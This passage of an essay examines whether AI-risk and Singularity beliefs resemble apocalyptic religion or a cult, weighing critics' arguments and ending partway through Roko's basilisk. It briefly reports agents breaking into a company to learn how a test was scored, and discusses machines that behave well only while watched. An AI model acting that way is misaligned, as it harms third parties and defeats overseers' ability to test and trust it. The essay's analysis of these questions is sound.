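The people Geraci described hoped for salvation by machine, whereas AI safety advocates fear the machines. The difference is clearest in Moravec, who wrote that "antisocial software would sell poorly" and that manufacturers would soon stop making it. If he was right, the market would keep software safe without a research field. Wiener's example of the bottle factory had already suggested otherwise, since its owner willingly bought a machine that could bankrupt him.

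Safety advocates also don't meet two of Geraci's criteria for apocalyptic belief. Apocalyptic believers think the outcome is certain, but advocates call for safety work because they think people can still change it. And someone who expects machines to kill everyone, with nothing to follow, holds a belief that Geraci would call eschatological rather than apocalyptic. Geraci listed the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned in 2000 that robotics and other new technologies might endanger the human species, among the critics of the movement he surveyed.

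The two groups overlapped, however. Geraci counted a 2008 essay by Vinge as advancing faith in the Singularity, though Vinge had named human extinction as a possible result. Good hoped for the intelligence explosion and worried about controlling it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, first aimed to speed up the creation of superhuman AI and turned to the risks some years later.

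*Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), a critical survey of AI speculation by the artist and scholar Dejan Grba, discusses a 2002 essay in which Bostrom defined existential risk. On Grba's reading, the definition covers a future in which people live sustainably and fairly but make no major technological progress, because humanity would then miss its "long-term potential". Someone who thinks this way fears AI partly because it might destroy a marvellous future. The hope for a better world makes this view closer to apocalypticism than plain dread is.

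### The Rapture of the Nerds

The phrase that made the comparison popular comes from Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), in which, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, a character calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds". A reviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books credits MacLeod with the first use and considers it clearly dismissive and ironic. The novelists Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross then joined two of their novellas under the title *The Rapture of the Nerds*. Doctorow says in *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)* (The Infinite Matrix, 2006) that they "nicked" the title from MacLeod.

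MacLeod therefore has the best claim to have coined "the Rapture of the Nerds", though the joke is short enough that someone may have made it before him. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, the political scientist Henry Farrell attributes the phrase to an "unkind critic" of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. A critic may well have used it about that book, but the joke is seven years older. Grba records a variant, "the rapture of the geeks".

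In the Rapture, God takes believers from a doomed earth to heaven, so the joke fits people who expect to upload their minds and leave their bodies behind, but not people who expect to be killed. Doctorow and Stross were not advocates of the Singularity. Geraci notes that Stross imagined domineering machines, some of which use uploaded human minds as currency, and that Doctorow built a murder mystery around uploading. Geraci thought their fiction still helped spread the ideas by making them familiar.

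### How the label reached the fearful

The first critics targeted people who were hopeful about the Singularity. The science writer John Horgan was, in his own words, the "token skeptic" at the 2008 Singularity Summit in San Jose, where he debated Kurzweil before hundreds of people. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalls that Kurzweil showed charts of accelerating technology, and that he responded by citing fields that had made little progress, including cancer, schizophrenia and the question of how brains make minds. At the time, he thought of the Singularity as a harmless cult for people too clever to worship God. That year, in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he called it an escapist, pseudoscientific fantasy that kept engineers from the world's real problems. The magazine's special report on the Singularity was mostly sceptical, but according to Geraci most of its contributors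 accepted that a computer could in principle equal the brain, though they thought this was centuries away.

Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, made a similar complaint in 2010. In a passage that Geraci quotes, he said that books about the Singularity were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops. Horvitz had made a comparison with the Rapture a year earlier.

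By 2016, two years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the religious label also covered people who feared AI. In his Zagreb talk, Cegłowski treated the hope of immortality and the fear that a self-improving machine would wipe out humanity as parts of one faith, which he called "Religion 2.0". According to Boing Boing's summary, his main worry was the kind of people it attracts, who reach absurd conclusions through long chains of abstract reasoning and feel sure of them. This criticism of how people reason could apply to a hopeful follower of Kurzweil or a frightened reader of Bostrom, and it doesn't depend on a comparison with the Book of Revelation.

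Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, used "religious" in another sense, to mean believed without evidence. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) took up the question that audiences asked him most often, whether machines would become so much smarter than people that humans would go extinct. He replied that the idea rests on unsupported assumptions and is therefore "more akin to a religious belief". His charge is close to that of fideism, or belief on faith without support from argument or observation, which the logician Selmer Bringsjord has made against believers in the Singularity.

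Kelly supported his conclusion with five claims, which he jokingly called heresies:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing.
2. Human minds are not general-purpose, and artificial ones will not be either.
3. The cost of imitating human thought in another material will limit how far anyone does it.
4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one factor in progress.

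The last is his best argument. A machine cannot cure cancer just by reading every paper on it, because someone has to run experiments and cells take time to respond. The same would hold for a machine trying to design a better machine. His fourth claim is weaker, because a machine does not need infinite intelligence to be dangerous, only enough to outmanoeuvre people. He said that experts had no measure of intelligence that would show exponential progress. METR's estimates of task length have since provided a partial one, for well-defined tasks.

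Kelly ended with the cargo cults of the Pacific, whose members, he wrote, still pray for the return of the aircraft that dropped goods on their islands during the Second World War. The comparison fits people who expect machines to deliver unimaginable wealth, but not the people Kelly had begun by answering, who feared extinction. He took their fears more seriously than his title suggests. He put the chance of an AI Singularity above zero, compared it to an asteroid strike, and agreed that engineers should build friendly AI.

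In a 2023 essay for *The Economist*, Farrell applied the religious label to both groups. He described a schism between one sect that worships progress and another "gripped by terror of godlike forces", and traced both to Vinge's 1993 essay. Kurzweil developed the optimistic side of Vinge's essay and Yudkowsky the fearful side. By 2023 many people called the fearful group "doomers", a usually hostile name for those who think AI is likely to cause catastrophe.

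Farrell based his comparison with religion partly on how people behaved. He likened the debates of Yudkowsky's followers, who call themselves rationalists, to medieval arguments about angels. He counted 113 uses of "we believe" in a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had himself called people worried about AI a "cult" a few months earlier. Farrell also mentioned that Yudkowsky is self-taught and wrote a 660,000-word *Harry Potter* story. A reader commented below the republished essay that these details attacked Yudkowsky and showed nothing about his ideas. The reader was right, but Farrell's main complaint was that both sects drew attention away from practical questions about communities, transparency and power. His example was Britain's 2023 summit on AI, whose organisers left such questions to a side event.

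Horgan no longer thinks the Singularity is funny. In his 2025 essay he says that ChatGPT took him by surprise and that several of the world's richest men now believe in some version of the Singularity. He counts effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations and that supports much AI safety work, among these versions. He objects that it values trillions of possible future people above those alive now, which he says gives ambitious billionaires an excuse. He does not discuss the fear that a machine will escape human control, but he himself warns of an AI catastrophe, saying that AI makes a third world war more likely.

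### Religious-studies work on the fearful

Geraci's material is about hope, but the 2019 symposium he introduced with Simon Robinson included work on fear. According to Geraci and Robinson, the anthropologist Beth Singler argued that existential hope and existential fear about AI both stem from anxiety. She had attended a small transhumanist conference in Britain and read LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded. Speakers at the conference wanted technology to abolish suffering and death, and Singler took their impatience with the present world as a sign of anxiety.

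Her main example from LessWrong was Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment named after the member who posted it. As Epstein explains it in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, a future superintelligence would want to do as much good as possible, and therefore to exist as early as possible. To give people a reason to hurry, it would torture forever anyone who had heard of it and did not help to build it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea, saying it had caused psychological damage to some readers.

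The basilisk is a story about damnation, and some members of the forum compared it at the time to the hell of Sunday school and to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the stakes are eternal. Singler considers such stories apocalyptic because, like prophecy, they contain a judgment of the present and a call to act. This standard is looser than Geraci's because it does not require a better world to follow. It would include many warnings with no religious content, such as those about climate change.

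Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, went further and described believers in the basilisk as the largest and most influential community built around fear of an artificial god. He offers no count of believers, and the founder of the forum where the idea began tried to suppress it. Epstein does allow that many people who discuss such scenarios may be joking. The story shows that some rationalists could frighten themselves with a version of hell, but it is poor evidence about why people work on AI safety.

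Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, makes the most direct comparison with the fearful version. Thelot sets out a pattern common to predictions of a violent transformation, and fits AI to it as follows:

1. The world is in a bad state, because human bodies and minds are flawed.
2. A prophecy says that AI will free people from their mortal bodies.
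3. A time of trials follows, as people lose their jobs and society is upended.
4. Humanity's survival comes into question, because the machine may not share human values.
5. A saviour intervenes, in this case the researcher who makes the machine safe.
6. Utopia arrives, with abundance and endless digital life.

Thelot also likens superintelligence to the Antichrist, since both are deceptive and pretend to be kind. The comparison with religion fits well partly because Thelot combines two sets of beliefs. The first, second and last steps come from the hopes of Moravec and Kurzweil, and the fourth comes from the warnings of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The whole pattern describes a person who holds both sets of beliefs, as Bostrom may. Somebody who fears an uncontrolled machine but does not want to live in a digital world fits only the middle of the pattern. Thelot nevertheless infers from the similarity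 that the warnings matter more as an expression of ancient anxieties and are "of less concern in the making of policy".

Grba is more careful to separate the Singularity from existential risk studies, the academic field that examines threats to humanity's survival. He uses religious terms mainly for the Singularity, which he says fuses religion with a love of technology. His complaints about existential risk studies are different. He says its scholars prefer speculating about AI to studying calamities for which there is plenty of data, have relied on the technology industry for money, and treat human interests as if everyone shared them. Readers can test these complaints without deciding whether the field resembles a religion.

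### Religious language among builders and advocates

Some people whom critics compare to religious believers have described themselves in religious language. Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion. Geraci praised him and similar authors for their "intellectual honesty" in stating spiritual claims openly.

Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who worked on self-driving cars, registered a church with the American tax authorities for the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He told *Wired* in 2017 that there was nothing to call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human except a god. He closed the church in 2021 and gave its remaining funds of about $172,000 to a civil rights organisation, then announced in 2023 that he was reviving it with a "couple thousand people". Epstein also interviewed Lincoln Cannon,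 a leading Mormon transhumanist, who said he saw the resurrection of the dead and the Singularity as the same thing.

Farrell found similar language among people who want AI to develop faster. Andreessen's manifesto has a list of "patron saints", and the founder of effective accelerationism, a movement for speeding up AI, calls the movement a "meta-religion". He may be half joking, since Epstein concedes that many such people are.

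These examples all come from people who welcome powerful machines. People who warned against such machines have also used religious language, but mostly for comparison. Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc*, for example, subtitled a comment on certain points where cybernetics "impinges on religion", discusses whether a creator can lose a game to his own creature. Wiener found this problem both in the Book of Job and in the program that had beaten its programmer at checkers.

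## Does the religious comparison count against the claims?

Belief in the Singularity, or in an AI catastrophe, could resemble apocalyptic religion in the ways that Geraci and later critics described and still be true. Anyone who wants to use the resemblance against the belief therefore needs a further argument. Critics have mainly used five: that the belief rests on faith, that predictions of this kind always fail, that people hold the belief because it meets a need, that it relies on enormous stakes multiplied by tiny probabilities, and that nothing could refute it.

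A good argument of this sort should count against false alarms without also counting against warnings that people ought to heed. Three cases help to check this:

- The followers of William Miller, an American preacher, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844 because of a calculation from the Book of Daniel.
- Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and worried that it would make atomic bombs possible. He did not yet know of any element that would sustain one.
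- An imaginary astronomer has tracked an asteroid for several weeks and calculates that it will hit the earth.

### Faith without evidence

The most formal version of the faith charge is that of Bringsjord and Bringsjord, in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*. They start from the New Testament's definition of faith as certainty about things that people hope for and do not see. They call a proposition "weighty-and-unseen" if it implies that some profound being exists, or some profound event occurs, that nobody has yet observed. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

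1. A person may reasonably believe such a proposition only with the support of a deductive argument (rationalism) or of direct perception (empiricism).
2. The claim that the Singularity will come within a century or so is such a proposition.
3. The abstract arguments for it fail.
4. Nobody has perceived the Singularity, and what people do perceive counts against it.
5. Belief in it is therefore fideism, which has no place in science or engineering.

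The Bringsjords demand proof or perception, but they allow weaker versions of each. While strong rationalism requires a proof, moderate rationalism accepts what they call an "evident" argument. The astronomer meets the moderate standard. She has not seen the collision, but it follows from the asteroid's observed positions and the laws of motion. Miller's followers also had an argument, but it assumed that a day in Daniel stands for a year, which is not evident.

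Szilard is a difficult case for the Bringsjords' standard. His reasoning in 1933 had a gap, because a chain reaction needs an element that gives off more neutrons than it absorbs, and he had not yet found one. If he had been certain that somebody would build a bomb, he would have been a fideist by this standard. But he only thought a bomb possible enough to look for the element and to worry about who else might find it. The standard applies to believing that an event will happen, and people often have good reason to prepare for an event that they only think might happen.

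Critics can fairly call the Singularity weighty and unseen, but their claim that the arguments for it fail is open to question. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers published an argument with explicit premises, the first of which is that human-level AI will eventually arrive unless something prevents it. A critic who thinks the argument fails has to say which premise is false. Someone who is only unsure of the premises should also be unsure of the conclusion, which is different from having no evidence for it.

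The Bringsjords' evidence from perception has not lasted. They pointed out that a sharp toddler was far better than any machine at communicating in ordinary language. Raw Story's *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* (2018) went further, saying that there was no evidence for the Singularity and that believing even in "mildly human-like AI" required considerable delusion. Chatbots now hold conversations that no toddler could follow. If the toddler's advantage was evidence against the Singularity, its loss must be some evidence for it, though perhaps not much.

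The physicist Michael Nielsen tried to work out how much uncertainty a reasonable person could have. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divided Vinge's prediction into three steps and multiplied their probabilities:

p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B)

| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A: people build machines of human-level intelligence within 100 years | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
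| B: those machines rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C: the world changes until it is unrecognisable | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| All three | 0.2% to 73% | 1% to 51% |

Nielsen argued that assigning the first step a probability such as 1 percent would require a deep insight into human thought that nobody had. He also cited a 1960 experiment in which people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 percent of the time. By his figures, even a determined sceptic should give the Singularity about a 1 in 500 chance.

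The calculation shows that a person can take the Singularity seriously without faith, but it doesn't show that the numbers are right. The lower limit depends on Nielsen's rule that no step may be given a probability below 10 percent, and a critic who has good reasons for 1 percent will not accept that rule. Nielsen was also estimating the chance of a transformation that might be good or bad, so estimating the chance of catastrophe requires a fourth step. If the chance that the transformation goes disastrously wrong is between 10 and 50 percent, the moderate range becomes roughly 0.1 to 26 percent.

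The charge of fideism therefore holds against people who are certain, including about the date. A critic of people who think the risk is worth attention has to ask where their probabilities come from, and often they come from personal judgment. Yudkowsky has held both kinds of view. In 2016 he said that nobody knew whether self-improving AI was near or far, but his 2025 book with Nate Soares is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

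### The record of failed predictions

Miller's followers were neither the first nor the last to be disappointed. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 occasions on which some notable person announced that the end of the world was coming, most of them connected with Judaism, Christianity or Islam. The argument from this record is simple:

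1. People have repeatedly predicted that the world would soon end or change completely.
2. Every such prediction that has come due has failed.
3. Predictions about superhuman AI are of the same kind.
4. They will therefore almost certainly fail as well.

Failed doomsday predictions are weaker evidence about the risk of extinction than they seem. Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction, so the list would contain only failures however great the danger had been. This gives no reason to think that the danger was high. The argument also doesn't apply to most of the prophets on the list. Christ's return, for example, would have left plenty of witnesses, so Miller's followers were wrong.

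Most of the dispute is about whether AI predictions belong on the list. The political theorist Judith Shklar faced a similar question in 1965, when scholars were calling communism a form of millennialism, the expectation of a perfect world to come. *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought* reports her reply that communists did not promise eternal salvation, and that historians of ideas should often draw distinctions rather than find continuities everywhere. An AI forecaster can say much the same, and Geraci granted the point when he contrasted measurable progress with a vision in the night.

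People who can choose the comparison, however, can choose one that suits them. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compared superhuman AI with the arrival of a newly capable species and asked how many other species die out as a result. The evidence included the share of large animals that disappeared shortly after humans reached their territory. By this comparison, AI looks very dangerous. Freitas Groff averaged several such comparisons and openly gave some of them less weight by intuition, so the result depends a good deal on personal judgment.

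A comparison is most useful when the cases share whatever made them succeed or fail. Miller's prediction failed because the Book of Daniel contains no information about 1844. The closest comparison for AI warnings is earlier AI forecasts, which have a poor record. Simon's and Minsky's predictions failed, and I. J. Good wrongly expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Vinge's thirty-year forecast expired in 2023, although he also wrote that a date as late as 2030 would not surprise him. These failures are a good reason to distrust an early date, but they are much weaker evidence that superhuman AI will never come, since people also made many failed attempts to fly before anyone succeeded.

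The science writer Michael Shermer took the predicted dates as a sign of faith. *In the Year 9595* (Shermer, 2012) describes the 2011 Singularity Summit in New York, where hundreds of people heard about progress toward Kurzweil's date of 2045, when Kurzweil would be 97. Shermer said he became suspicious whenever a soothsayer placed the biggest event in history within his own lifetime. He preferred what he called the Copernican principle, that "we are not special", and wished that a futurist would for once predict something for the year 7510.

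A reader of the column supplied something close to what Shermer wanted: Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which imagined machines gaining on humanity over a hundred thousand years. Shermer's rule is useful because audiences reward prophets who promise something soon. But it can't settle a question by itself, since every event happens in somebody's lifetime. Szilard's generation was special in one respect, because the neutron had been known only since 1932. The present generations are unusual as well, because computers are less than a century old.

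The record of failure is still a sensible starting point. Suppose that only 1 in 1,000 warnings of this kind is true, and that evidence like that for the AI warning turns up for 50 percent of true warnings and 1 percent of false ones. Out of 100,000 warnings, 100 are true and 99,900 are false, so the evidence accompanies 50 true warnings and 999 false ones. A warning with this evidence therefore has a 50 in 1,049 chance of being true, or about 4.8 percent. It is still probably false, but few people would ignore a 4.8 percent chance of their own death.

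Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to religion in Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, starting with odds of a billion to one against the Book of Mormon. Mormons say readers will know the book is true by a burning feeling in the heart. Yudkowsky asked how likely people would be to feel this if the book were false and they had been told to expect it. Since it would be fairly likely, the feeling barely changes the odds.

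Miller's calculation has the same weakness, because the Book of Daniel would read the same whether or not Christ was due in 1844. The astronomer may also start with odds of a million to one against a collision. But weeks of measurements could easily be 100 million times more likely if the asteroid is on a collision course than if it is not, raising the probability of a collision to 99 percent.

The factor of 50 in the AI example is invented, and a critic can fairly say that the true figure is close to 1. Clever people often produce persuasive arguments for false conclusions, as Cegłowski pointed out with his strangers in robes, so the existence of such arguments is weak evidence. The behaviour of actual machines is harder to dismiss in this way. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a company to learn how a test was scored. Such behaviour is more likely if the advocates are right about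 badly specified goals, though nobody can say how much more likely.

### Beliefs that meet a need

Shermer also offered an explanation for the Singularity's appeal. However distressing the news, believers could look forward to a prize just over the horizon. He joked that he was in favour of immortality himself, but noted that billions of people throughout history had wished for it and accepted unprovable ways to get it. This suggests a debunking argument, which attacks a belief through its cause:

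1. People believe in the Singularity or an AI catastrophe because the belief meets a psychological need, such as the hope of immortality or the wish to live at an important time.
2. That need would produce the belief whether or not it was true.
3. If a belief would have arisen either way, the fact that people hold it is no evidence for it.
4. Their belief therefore gives nobody else a reason to share it.

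An emotional need may well explain why some people believe the claims, but this is difficult to show for any particular person. Hope of immortality does not explain the beliefs of people who expect AI to kill them, so critics must attribute a different need to them, such as a taste for drama. Somebody could then explain the sceptics' views in the same way, by a wish for comfort. Yudkowsky came close to doing so when he told Horgan that he was arguing against a "sense of eternal normality", the feeling that a civilisation only a few decades old would surely last forever.

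When Horgan asked why he was wrong to call the Singularity an escapist, pseudoscientific fantasy, Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to forecast facts by psychoanalysing people, and that this never works. Some people will be escapist whatever computer science turns out to allow, he said, so finding a few of them is not strong evidence about machines. He gave the example of a belief in goblins in the closet, which most people reject because it is childish, though he thought the right method was to open the closet and look.

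On this reply, a need could produce the belief whether or not it is true. If the debunking argument succeeds, the believer's conviction is no longer a reason to believe, but this gives no reason to think the belief is false.

The argument succeeds when the believer's conviction was the claim's only support. Miller's followers wanted Christ to return, and once their calculation is gone there is nothing else to examine. The astronomer may want fame, but colleagues can check for the asteroid with their own telescopes. Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs in 1932 and left Germany in 1933 after the Nazis came to power. Either experience might have made him afraid of such weapons regardless of the physics. But in 1939 experiments showed that uranium gives off the extra neutrons a chain reaction needs, so the case for taking the danger seriously no longer depended on his state of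 mind.

An advocate's psychology, like their motive, matters little in judging published arguments about AI risk and more in judging personal estimates of it. Listeners should give an estimate less weight if they learn that the person making it badly wants to live at the turning point of history.

Some critics trace the belief to an older religious hope and leave the believer's psychology aside. According to *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, the philosopher Hans Blumenberg objected in 1966 that scholars were using such ancestry to discredit modern ideas by making them look like illegitimate copies of religious ones. Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, does trace transhumanism to ancient hopes of transforming the body and society, which people could express only through religion and magic before the Enlightenment.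 But the ancestry of a hope does not show whether anyone can fulfil it. People told stories about human flight for thousands of years before they built an aeroplane.

The sociologist James Hughes, then a director of the World Transhumanist Association, made a more useful criticism from psychology in a book that Bostrom co-edited. *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (Hughes, 2008) defines millennialism much as Geraci defines apocalypticism, with a redeemer who casts down the evil and raises up the righteous. Hughes finds it in Europe, India and China, and also in revolutionary socialism and fascism, which claimed to rest on science or the nation instead of prophecy. So scientific language does not protect a movement from this way of thinking, which is awkward for advocates.

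Hughes argued that millennial thinking leads people to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks and to respond badly, and that people who recognise the pattern can correct for it. He did not conclude that the risks are imaginary. In *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, the Mormon transhumanist Cannon (2008) summarises the main dangers Hughes described as utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalist passivity and exclusive messianism, the belief that only some chosen group or person can save everyone. Critics can look for each of these in what advocates say.

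Most advocates are not fatalists. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who thought divine forces control the end of the world were less likely to support efforts to prevent it. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes a study that links such beliefs to whether people want to prevent or ignore threats, including AI. Advocates who spend their careers on prevention do not behave like the passive believers in these studies.

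They also don't blame the danger on evil people. Yudkowsky (2006) begins *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a draft of his chapter for the same book as Hughes's, by observing that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, since even reckless scientists and greedy companies need the world to pursue their goals.

The charge of messianism is fairer. When Horgan asked Yudkowsky what he would do as king of the world, Yudkowsky imagined a Manhattan Project on an island, where very highly paid researchers could study AGI without their publications bringing the end of the world closer. He called the scenario an impossible thought experiment. Still, Hughes warned about this sort of plan, in which a small, secluded group saves everyone, and advocates who propose one should explain why wider cooperation would not work better.

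### Pascal's wager

Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists because an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. Critics say that AI risk advocates reason in the same way about a very large loss:

1. Advocates multiply the probability of catastrophe by an enormous loss.
2. If the loss is large enough, the product is huge even when the probability is negligible.
3. Reasoning that works for negligible probabilities would work for any threat that anyone can invent.
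4. Nobody should act on such reasoning.

Multiplying a probability by a loss is not a mistake in itself, and insurers do it every day. The trouble begins when the probability is so small that the size of the loss does all the work, and this depends on the numbers. Suppose that a safety programme costs $1 billion and removes one tenth of whatever risk there is. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the result is as follows:

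| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | 0.08 | $12.5 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 800 | $1.25 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 1 in 20 | 400 million | 40 million | $25 |

Charities can save a life for roughly $5,000 by giving out mosquito nets. The safety programme is a ridiculous way to spend money at odds of 1 in 10 billion, but at 1 in 1,000 it compares well with mosquito nets, even without assuming infinite or astronomical stakes.

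The comparison with Pascal becomes apt when an advocate defends the programme in the top row by counting future people. If 10 quadrillion people might live in the future, a risk of 1 in 10 billion means a million expected deaths, and the programme prevents 100,000 of them at $10,000 each. The programme now looks respectable instead of absurd, though the probability is the same and nobody has learned anything about AI. Someone could use the same multiplication to defend protection against an angry god. With probabilities this small, nobody can tell whether the work helps or does harm either, because safety research might speed up development of the dangerous machine by about as much as it makes the machine safer.

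The probability that matters is the chance that the money changes the outcome, which gives critics another reply. Even if the risk is 1 in 20, a programme that removes only a millionth of that risk prevents 400 expected deaths, at a cost of $2.5 million each. An advocate with a good case for a high risk still has to show that the proposed research would reduce it.

The objection fully applies to Miller's followers, who believed that eternal souls were at stake but had no evidence for the date. It does not apply to the astronomer, whose prediction has a 99 percent probability. Szilard recalled a 1939 conversation in which the physicist Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" and explained that he meant about 10 percent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10 percent is not remote if people may die of it.

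Many advocates claim a probability much closer to Fermi's than to the one in Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky told Horgan it was possible but improbable that there would be no intelligence explosion, in which case the effort spent on AI safety should have gone to mosquito nets. He may be wrong, but a critic who thinks so has to argue about the probability, because comparing his argument to Pascal's wager doesn't answer the claim that disaster is likely.

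### Claims that nothing could refute

Critics sometimes add that advocates can explain away any evidence:

1. A claim deserves scientific attention only if some observation could count against it.
2. No observation could count against the prediction of an AI catastrophe. A machine that behaves well may be waiting for its chance, and every quiet year only moves the date.
3. The prediction does not deserve scientific attention.

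The requirement in the opening premise is easier to meet than critics may expect. Miller's followers met it by naming a day, and their prediction proved false. Some of them then decided that the event had taken place in heaven, which no observation could contradict. Szilard also risked being wrong. He tried several elements without success before anyone knew that uranium atoms split, and the uranium experiments of 1939 could have failed too. The astronomer's prediction can be tested every clear night.

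The claim that no observation could count against the advocates is partly unfair. Yudkowsky described the intelligence explosion to Horgan in terms that could turn out to be false. Suppose a machine improves itself, and each improvement helps it find another one k times as large. If k is 0.5, the gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, so their total never exceeds 2 and the process fizzles out. If k is 1.5, the tenth gain is about 38 times the first. Yudkowsky granted that either could happen and asked what people should expect to see in a world where the process fizzles.

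One of Yudkowsky's answers was that if programmers could not push a machine past the human level, returns on better hardware and software should have diminished once chess programs passed the best human players, and they did not. He added that humans became far more capable than chimpanzees without needing vastly bigger brains. Both observations could have gone the other way, but he already knew the results when he cited them, so he did not risk being wrong about them. Chess is also a narrow test, since a program can keep improving at it without being able to redesign itself.

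Critics have been no more willing to set tests. The Bringsjords did offer one when they cited the toddler, and the evidence has since gone against them. Shermer asked whether Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, felt flushed with pride. Its chief designer told him that Watson knew it had won, because he had told it so. That exchange was about machine consciousness, but the danger that advocates describe does not depend on a machine having feelings. Shermer also predicted that the Singularity was ten years away "and always will be", which no observation could confirm. A human-level machine in this century would refute his other forecast, that AI was centuries from matching human intelligence.

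Forecasts with dates are easier to check. If 2030 passes without superhuman intelligence, Vinge's forecast will have failed by his own account. Yudkowsky gave Horgan no date because he thought no graph could show when machines would become capable of strong self-improvement. Leaving out a date was reasonable given what he knew, but it removes the simplest way to test his claim.

He did describe worlds in which his institute's work would turn out to be unnecessary. In one, the methods engineers develop to control weaker AI systems keep working as the systems reach and pass human ability. Researchers can check for this with each new generation of models, and a long run of successes would count against his view. But a machine clever enough to recognise a test might behave well only while people were watching. Good behaviour would then be nearly as likely from a dangerous machine as from a safe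 one, so it would be very weak evidence of safety. Critics are right that this suspicion could be used to explain away any result, unless researchers can find some other way to learn what a machine is trying to do.

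## The charge of fanaticism

Critics who call AI risk advocates a cult are usually accusing them of bad behaviour, for instance of obeying a leader, punishing doubters or being willing to do terrible things for the cause. This is a separate charge from believing something on poor evidence, which a person can do while treating everyone decently. Claims about behaviour are easier to check than claims about hidden hopes and fears, because they concern events that either happened or did not.

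### What counts as a cult

There seems to be no agreed definition of a cult. *How to prevent EA from ever turning into a cult*, an anonymous post on a forum for effective altruists, reports that its writer found no established academic definition or checklist, even for the more neutral term "highly demanding group". The writer settled on a closed group that relies on a higher cause and social pressure to motivate people. The psychologist Margaret Singer emphasized power. In her list of warning signs, which Brailey's *Common Properties of Potentially Destructive and Dangerous Cults* (2007) reproduces, members treat the leader as the supreme authority and cannot appeal to any system of justice outside the group.

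Four kinds of conduct cover most of what critics mean:

- **Deference:** members accept the leader's judgment as final.
- **Isolation:** the group cuts members off from family, friends or outside information.
- **Punishment of dissent:** people who disagree lose their place, income or friends.
- **Readiness for extreme acts:** members break the law, or hurt themselves or others, for the cause.

An odd belief meets none of these conditions by itself. Someone can think that machines will probably kill everyone and still work at a bank and argue about it with sceptical friends.

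### Yudkowsky on cults

Yudkowsky argued in *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, which a LessWrong rerun dates to 12 December 2007, that groups with ordinary purposes can also turn bad. He began with press allegations that senior Wikipedia administrators on a secret mailing list had become obsessed with banning critics, and had banned one productive editor because an administrator took the productivity as a sign of spying. Yudkowsky thought that if the allegations were true, ordinary human nature was enough to explain the behaviour, without any hidden flaw in the idea of an encyclopaedia.

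He compared a group trying to avoid cultishness to a house in hot weather, which stays cool only while the air conditioner runs. Calling itself rational does not make a group safer, he wrote, just as a sign reading "Cold!" does not cool a house. He thought people should ask "How much cultishness and where?" instead of whether a group is a cult. He said this could be examined even in science, by checking whether journals favour famous authors and how well blind review works.

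The essay gives one detailed example and doesn't count how many causes went wrong, so the "every" in its title is a guess. One reader objected that the comparison with heat would be strictly true only if there were more possible cultish groups than sane ones. Another wondered whether people who study bias become more honest or just better at rationalising. If Yudkowsky was right, the worry applies to LessWrong, which he founded two years later for people who had an unusual goal and thought highly of reason.

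### Roko's basilisk

Critics often present Roko's basilisk, a future machine that tortures people who knew of it and did not help build it, as if it were a LessWrong doctrine. Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, an account from inside the community, quotes the July 2010 post in which the user Roko proposed the idea as an objection to one of Yudkowsky's proposals.

The argument came from decision theory. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each receive $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays more, so the standard theory recommends it. But a player who faces an exact copy of itself knows that both will make the same move, which leaves a choice between $10 and $1. Yudkowsky had proposed a theory on which such players cooperate, even if they live at different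 times. Roko's argument went roughly as follows:

1. If people can predict exactly what a later machine will do, its policy can influence them before it exists.
2. A superintelligence that acted on humanity's ideal values would want people to build it as early as possible.
3. It might therefore punish everyone who knew about existential risks and did not give all their disposable income to reducing them.
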